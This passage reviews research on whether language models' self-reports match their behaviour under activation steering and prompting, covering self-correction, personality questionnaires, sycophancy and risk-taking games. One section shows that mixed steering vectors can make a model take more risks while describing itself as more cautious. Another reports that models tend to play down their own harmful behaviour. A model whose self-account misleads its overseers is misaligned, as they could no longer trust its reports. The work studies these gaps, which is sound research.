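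Llama-3.3-70B corrected itself most often. When steered toward body positions during a question about probability, it first discussed standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation. It restarted in 7.4% of answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. Vectors made from random Wikipedia articles produced a similar rate in the large model (3.6%), so the effect didn't depend on one way of making vectors.

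A restart isn't good evidence that a steered model has noticed anything odd about its activations. The researchers gave the beginnings of steered, off-topic answers to the same model without steering, as if it had written them itself. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of its corrections improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering, if anything, hinders self-correction.

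Instructions can strengthen this self-correction. When told to stop and return to the question if it noticed itself drifting, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of answers and improved in 14.8%. A prompt can partly undo the effect of a steering vector even while the vector is active.

It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic after a restart, since the steering continues. One possibility is that the corrected text keeps it on track, because a model tends to continue whatever it has been writing. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 successful recoveries, scoring text written under steering for relevance:

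| Text under steering | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| Answer from the beginning | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic passage from the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after correcting itself | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage raised the score by 21.8 points, a little under half of the 45.8-point gain after a real correction. The rest of that gain could come from the wording of the correction, which may reject the wrong topic more clearly than an ordinary passage does, or from an internal process that counteracts the vector. Such a process is plausible because setting 26 internal features linked to self-correction to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, while zeroing random features did not reduce them.

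Selection may also explain part of the gap. The researchers chose these 447 answers because the model had recovered successfully, so the text after the correction was bound to score well. They did not filter the continuations of the on-topic passages this way. Including the restarts that failed would make the comparison fairer.

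## Does a model's account of itself change together with its behaviour?

A model's account of itself often doesn't change together with its behaviour. In the most direct test so far, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) steered four models toward risk and measured both the models' self-reports and how much risk they chose to take. Some vectors changed only the self-reports, and others changed only the choices. Prompting with the texts used to build the vectors gave a broadly similar pattern, so for risk-taking the main split is between self-report and behaviour rather than between prompting and steering.

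### Personas and questionnaires

Questionnaires take much less work to run than behavioural tests, so they would be very useful if models' answers predicted their behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models two personality questionnaires and a set of tasks adapted from psychology. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched sides. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists have found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

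Han and colleagues then used prompts to give the models personas. An agreeable persona greatly raised self-reported agreeableness but had only a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy. A self-controlled persona raised self-reported self-control but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that a model's self-description and behaviour change separately. A prompt to be agreeable practically supplies the answers to a questionnaire about agreeableness, but it gives little guidance on whether to change sides in a moral dilemma. Even in people, correlations between broad personality traits and a specific behaviour rarely exceed 0.20, so a persona prompt could fully instil the intended trait and still barely affect sycophancy.

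### Asking about a specific intention

In June 2026, many of the same researchers tried a more specific questionnaire in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They used the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts a particular behaviour from people's intentions and attitudes toward it. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. A model might rate whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game, rather than whether it is cautious in general.

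They tested 11 models, with the questionnaire and the task either in the same conversation or in separate ones. These are the average correlations between self-report and behaviour. The honesty row uses the model's attitude to expressing well-calibrated confidence, and the others use its stated intention:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
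| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| A text version of the IAT | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Without the IAT, the average correlation within a conversation was 0.40, similar to the figure for people. Broad personality traits predicted almost nothing in the same three tasks, with correlations of at most 0.07.

The sycophancy result did not hold because the behaviour changed. Models' self-reports correlated fairly well across the two settings (0.59), but how much they gave in to others did not (−0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues think that a question about a policy works as a weak instruction to follow it, because a model that has just rated its intention to defer to others still has the idea of deferring in its context when the task begins. If so, part of the correlation measures the questionnaire's effect as a prompt.

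Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations. Personas generally made self-reports more consistent, but they didn't restore the correlation in any of the other nine models.

The negative correlation for the IAT means that models appeared to give more stereotyped answers when they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a prejudice backfire, but the way they calculated the correlation suggests a more mundane explanation. Each questionnaire had two versions about opposite policies, which for the IAT were sorting words without bias and sorting them quickly by intuition. They adjusted the sign of the behaviour score for each policy so that a positive correlation would mean the model did what it had reported.

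Suppose a model has a bias score of 0.6 whichever policy the questionnaire describes, and rates its intention to follow the unbiased policy at 5 and the intuitive one at 2. After the adjustment, the pairs of scores could be (5, −0.6) and (2, 0.6). These have a perfect negative correlation, even though the model's intentions had no effect on its bias. The real IAT scores were almost the same in both settings (a correlation of 0.98), which is consistent with this explanation. The models may have endorsed fairness while giving stereotyped answers in both settings.

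### Whose behaviour is the model describing?

A model's self-report could fail to predict its behaviour because it isn't really about that model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. In one, the models estimated, for each of many exam subjects, how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The 12 entries included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, each with and without reasoning.

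| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

Frontier models were not detectably better than small models at predicting their own behaviour. Models seem to answer questions about their behaviour mostly from a general idea of how AI assistants behave, and they seem to tend to play down their own harmful behaviour. If so, an intervention that changes one model's behaviour would not change that general idea, so there would be no reason to expect the model's self-report to change too.

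Models' ratings of their own altruism also differ from their behaviour, though the size of the gap is hard to interpret. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) tested 24 models in three ways. The models rated their own altruism, chose between a selfish and a helpful option in 17 scenarios, and sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "self-interest" and "other-interest". On average, they rated themselves 77.5% altruistic but chose the helpful option 65.6% of the time.

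Those percentages come from different scales. The self-rating is an average of answers from 1 to 7, while the behaviour score depends on how demanding the scenarios are, and one involved swimming out to a drowning stranger. With easier scenarios, the gap could disappear. The models were also advising a friend rather than choosing for themselves, which may matter. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found a correlation of 0.89 between models' behavioural profiles in two kinds of advice, but only 0.63 between their profiles in first-person decisions and in carrying out tasks.

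Andric calls the word-sorting test an IAT but acknowledges that it doesn't measure unconscious attitudes. Behaviour correlated at 0.22 with the sorting scores and at 0.36 with the self-ratings. Neither correlation was significant, but 24 models are too few to rule out a moderate one. In a pilot with eight models, the correlation between sorting scores and behaviour was −0.63, so small samples of models can be misleading.

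Models' descriptions of themselves are sometimes less flattering than their behaviour. *Your LLM, Your Style* found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire answers and behaviour in nine models. The largest gap was in impulsiveness when upset, and the answers often indicated more of it than the behaviour did. The mismatch also appears outside artificial games. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models' descriptions of how they typically handle everyday agent tasks, such as what they do when a user's requirements conflict, only partly matched what they did.

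### Steering both measures

All these studies compared self-reports and behaviour under different prompts. With steering, a researcher can add the same vector while the model fills in a questionnaire and while it plays a game. In their October study, Kocielnik and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B.

The model played two games. In the Columbia Card Task, a player faces 32 face-down cards. Most earn points, but a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump adds money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the player loses the money. In both games, the model had to choose in advance how many cards to turn over or how many times to pump.

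One of the two questionnaires asks about broad personality and doesn't mention risk. The researchers combined its scores into a profile associated with risk-taking in people. People tend to take more risks if they are outgoing and open to experience but not very anxious, agreeable or conscientious. The other questionnaire asks how likely the respondent is to do each of 30 risky things, such as bungee jumping or betting a day's income on horses.

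The team built steering vectors with nine methods, drawing on four kinds of source. They steered toward and away from risk, took the difference, and divided it by the standard deviation of the effects of random vectors. An effect counted only if it was more than 3.5 of these units from the random average, in the intended direction. The table gives the median effects in these units:

| Source of the vectors | Example | Choices | Self-report |
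|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | "Flip as many cards as possible" | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices | Activations when it chose many cards, minus activations when it chose few | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | "seeks thrills and adventure" | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality descriptions | "outgoing, energetic, sociable" | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The researchers tested each method on every model and measure. Vectors from the two kinds of description passed the threshold in 31 of 40 tests of self-report but in none of the 40 tests of choices. Vectors from the model's own choices passed in all 16 tests of choices, but they changed self-report about as little as a random vector did. Task instructions passed in 11 of 16 tests of choices and 24 of 32 tests of self-report.

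Even with steering at up to eight times the standard strength, descriptions had no reliable effect on choices, and own-choice vectors had none on self-report. By the logic of state-trace analysis, a single variable that raises both measures can't produce these results, because own-choice vectors affected choices more than descriptions did but affected self-report less.

### What did the vectors contain?

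Task instructions seem to be the exception, since they moved both measures. But an instruction to turn over as many cards as possible mentions quantity as well as risk, so the vector could work by making the model favour large numbers. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues made 12 vectors from surface features, such as the difference between "Always turn over many cards" and "Always turn over few cards". In the card game, this many-versus-few vector had a larger effect than the one made from commands to take risks.

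They then removed these 12 directions from the original vectors. The task-instruction vectors kept about two thirds of their effect on self-report but only 32% of their effect on choices, which was no longer distinguishable from a random vector's effect at any strength. The own-choice vectors kept 74% of their effect on choices.

The 32% may underestimate how much of the vector concerned risk. In this game, a player takes risks by turning over many cards, so removing the idea of "many cards" also removes part of what the instruction asked for. A game in which the risky option involved a smaller number would separate risk from large numbers.

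A more serious problem is that the own-choice vectors may represent how favourable a game is rather than how willing the model is to take risks. To build them, the researchers showed a model games with different numbers of loss cards and different gains and penalties, then sorted the games by how many cards the model would turn over. Turning over more cards makes sense when a game has few loss cards and a small penalty. A gambler who thinks the odds have improved will bet more without becoming any bolder, and we wouldn't expect his answers to a personality questionnaire to change.

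The vectors' poor transfer between games fits this suspicion. A vector built from one game had only 7% as much effect on the other game as the other game's own vector. If a disposition is a pattern across situations, as the trait view holds, these vectors changed how the model played one game rather than its disposition to take risks.

### Different directions, some shared processing

The vectors that moved choices were nearly at right angles to those that moved self-report. Absolute cosine similarity was on average 0.41 higher between vectors that moved the same measure than between vectors that moved different ones. The statistical test of this pattern gave p = 0.049 in all four models, but that was the lowest value it could give, because there are only 21 ways to divide the seven vectors into two for choices and five for self-report.

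Angles are weak evidence, since nearly perpendicular vectors can steer the same behaviour about equally well. A better test is to remove from each vector whatever it shares with the vectors for the other measure. When the researchers did this with the task-instruction and own-choice vectors, the vectors kept between 92% and 102% of their effects, so the small overlap between the two groups evidently contributed little to those effects.

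They also removed directions from the model's activations, at every layer and token, while it was being steered. This blocks both the initial steering and later processing along those directions. Removing the directions derived from one source reduced the effects of other sources on the same measure, on average to between 32% and 61% of their original size. In one case the reduction extended to the other measure, when removing the own-choice directions cut the task instructions' effect on self-report to 29% of its original size.

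So vectors can start in different directions and still depend on some of the same later steps. Those steps may have little to do with risk. When the researchers removed the 12 surface-feature directions from the activations, steering no longer changed self-reports, whereas removing 12 random directions made almost no difference. But removing the surface-feature directions also changed the answers of unsteered models, so it may have disrupted how a model turns any internal state into a rating.

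### Pushing the two measures apart

Kocielnik and colleagues next mixed a vector that changed choices with one that changed self-report. Suppose the first raises risk-taking by 40 units and self-reported risk-taking by 1, and the second raises self-reported risk-taking by 8 and doesn't affect choices. Adding half of each vector raises risk-taking by about 20 and self-reported risk-taking by about 4.5. Subtracting half of the second instead still raises risk-taking by about 20 but lowers self-reported risk-taking by about 3.5, so the model takes more risks while describing itself as more cautious.

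Mixtures designed to move the two measures together succeeded 91% of the time. Mixtures designed to move them in opposite directions had success rates ranging from 69% in OLMo to 89% in Qwen. These figures leave out cases where the self-report vector didn't move the relevant questionnaire score. Including those cases lowers the average success rate for opposite movement from 77.4% to 70.5%.

This result matters more in practice than in theory, because it follows from the earlier results if the effects of two vectors roughly add up. Someone with access to a model's activations could make it describe itself as cautious while it took more risks, about as easily as the reverse. A larger share of the self-report vector made self-reports and behaviour move in opposite directions more reliably, but it cut the effect on the card game from 42.4 units to 8.8.

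### The same texts as prompts

The researchers then gave the models the texts behind the vectors as system prompts. The own-choice vectors have no text, so this comparison covers only the other sources. For each text, the researchers calculated how much of its total effect was on choices:

share = effect on choices ÷ (size of effect on choices + size of effect on self-report)

A text that moves choices by 2 and self-report by 6 has a share of 0.25. These are the medians for the four models:

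| Text | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Command to take risks in the card game | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Command to take risks in the balloon game | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Statement of intent to seek gains in the card game | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Statement of intent to seek gains in the balloon game | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Description of a thrill-seeker | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Description of a risk-taker in several areas of life | 0.06 | 0.19 |
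| Personality description | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Under both methods, commands affected choices much more, relative to self-report, than descriptions of a person did. Across all 28 combinations of text and model, the rank correlation between the two columns was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.80). Within single models it ranged from 0.18 to 0.57 and was never significant, but each of these correlations was based on only seven texts.

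Prompting and steering do disagree on the statements of intent. As prompts, the statements affected choices and self-report about equally, but as vectors they affected mainly self-report. If prompts reached something like explicit attitudes and steering something like implicit ones, we would expect the opposite. In 21 of the 28 combinations, choices accounted for a larger share of the prompt's effect than of the vector's. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that a prompt acts partly as an instruction about the task, whereas a vector adds no text about it.

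At the standard steering strength, a prompt also typically moved the model 11 times as much as the matching vector. The thrill-seeking vector had about 1% of its prompt's effect on choices and 6% of its effect on self-report. At eight times the standard strength, these figures rose to only 7% and 21%. Every prompt in the comparison moved choices in the intended direction. The result of none in 40 therefore applies to vectors made from descriptions, and doesn't rule out getting a model to take risks by describing a risk-taker in a prompt.

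Prompts can also override steering in self-reports. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering changed a model's answers to forced-choice personality questions, but the effect disappeared when the prompt described a character. Both methods could still be acting on the same belief, because a steering vector has little effect on an answer that the prompt has already made nearly certain.

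### How far does the result extend?

The "behaviour" in these games was also a statement, because the model only said how many cards it would turn over. The experiment compared general descriptions of a character with a specific numerical choice, and some of the split between them may come from that difference in format. The same may be true of the split between the IAT and ordinary questionnaires. In the balloon game, the models rarely answered with a bare number, so the researchers calculated the scores from the roughly 4% of probability that the models gave to such answers.

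A closer match would be to steer the models and ask what they intend to do in the same game, using questions like those in the June study. If own-choice vectors changed their answers, the present result would mostly reflect the gap between a broad trait and a specific task. People show that gap too. In a large 2017 study by Frey and others, which Kocielnik and colleagues cite, answers to different risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but behavioural tests of risk-taking correlated only weakly with the questionnaires and with each other.

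Risk-taking may also be an unusual case. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered Qwen2.5-7B with a vector built from altruistic and selfish answers to moral dilemmas. In a game where the model received $100 and could share it with another player, its average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55. A vector for a trait can therefore change choices, even in a small model. The results may differ because Sun and Zhang's model wrote a short justification along with its decision, so steering could affect more text, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues measured only next-token probabilities. Some of the dilemmas used to build the vector were also about charitable giving, which is similar to sharing money in the game.

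As Sun and Zhang steered harder with their forgiveness vector, another model rated the answers as more forgiving, but in several games the steered model's choices became less forgiving. In a game about trusting a player who had previously betrayed it, the model talked about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around $30. Such caution could be a sensible way to forgive someone, and the amount of money may be a poor measure of forgiveness. Still, a researcher who judged the vector only by the model's words would have been wrong about its effect on how much the model sent.

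The split may be smaller in frontier models, since Smolin and Wilder found that the most capable models were more consistent, though only in their beliefs about the world. Training may also be able to connect what models say about themselves with what they do. In a 2025 study cited by Kocielnik and colleagues, Betley and others fine-tuned models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking.
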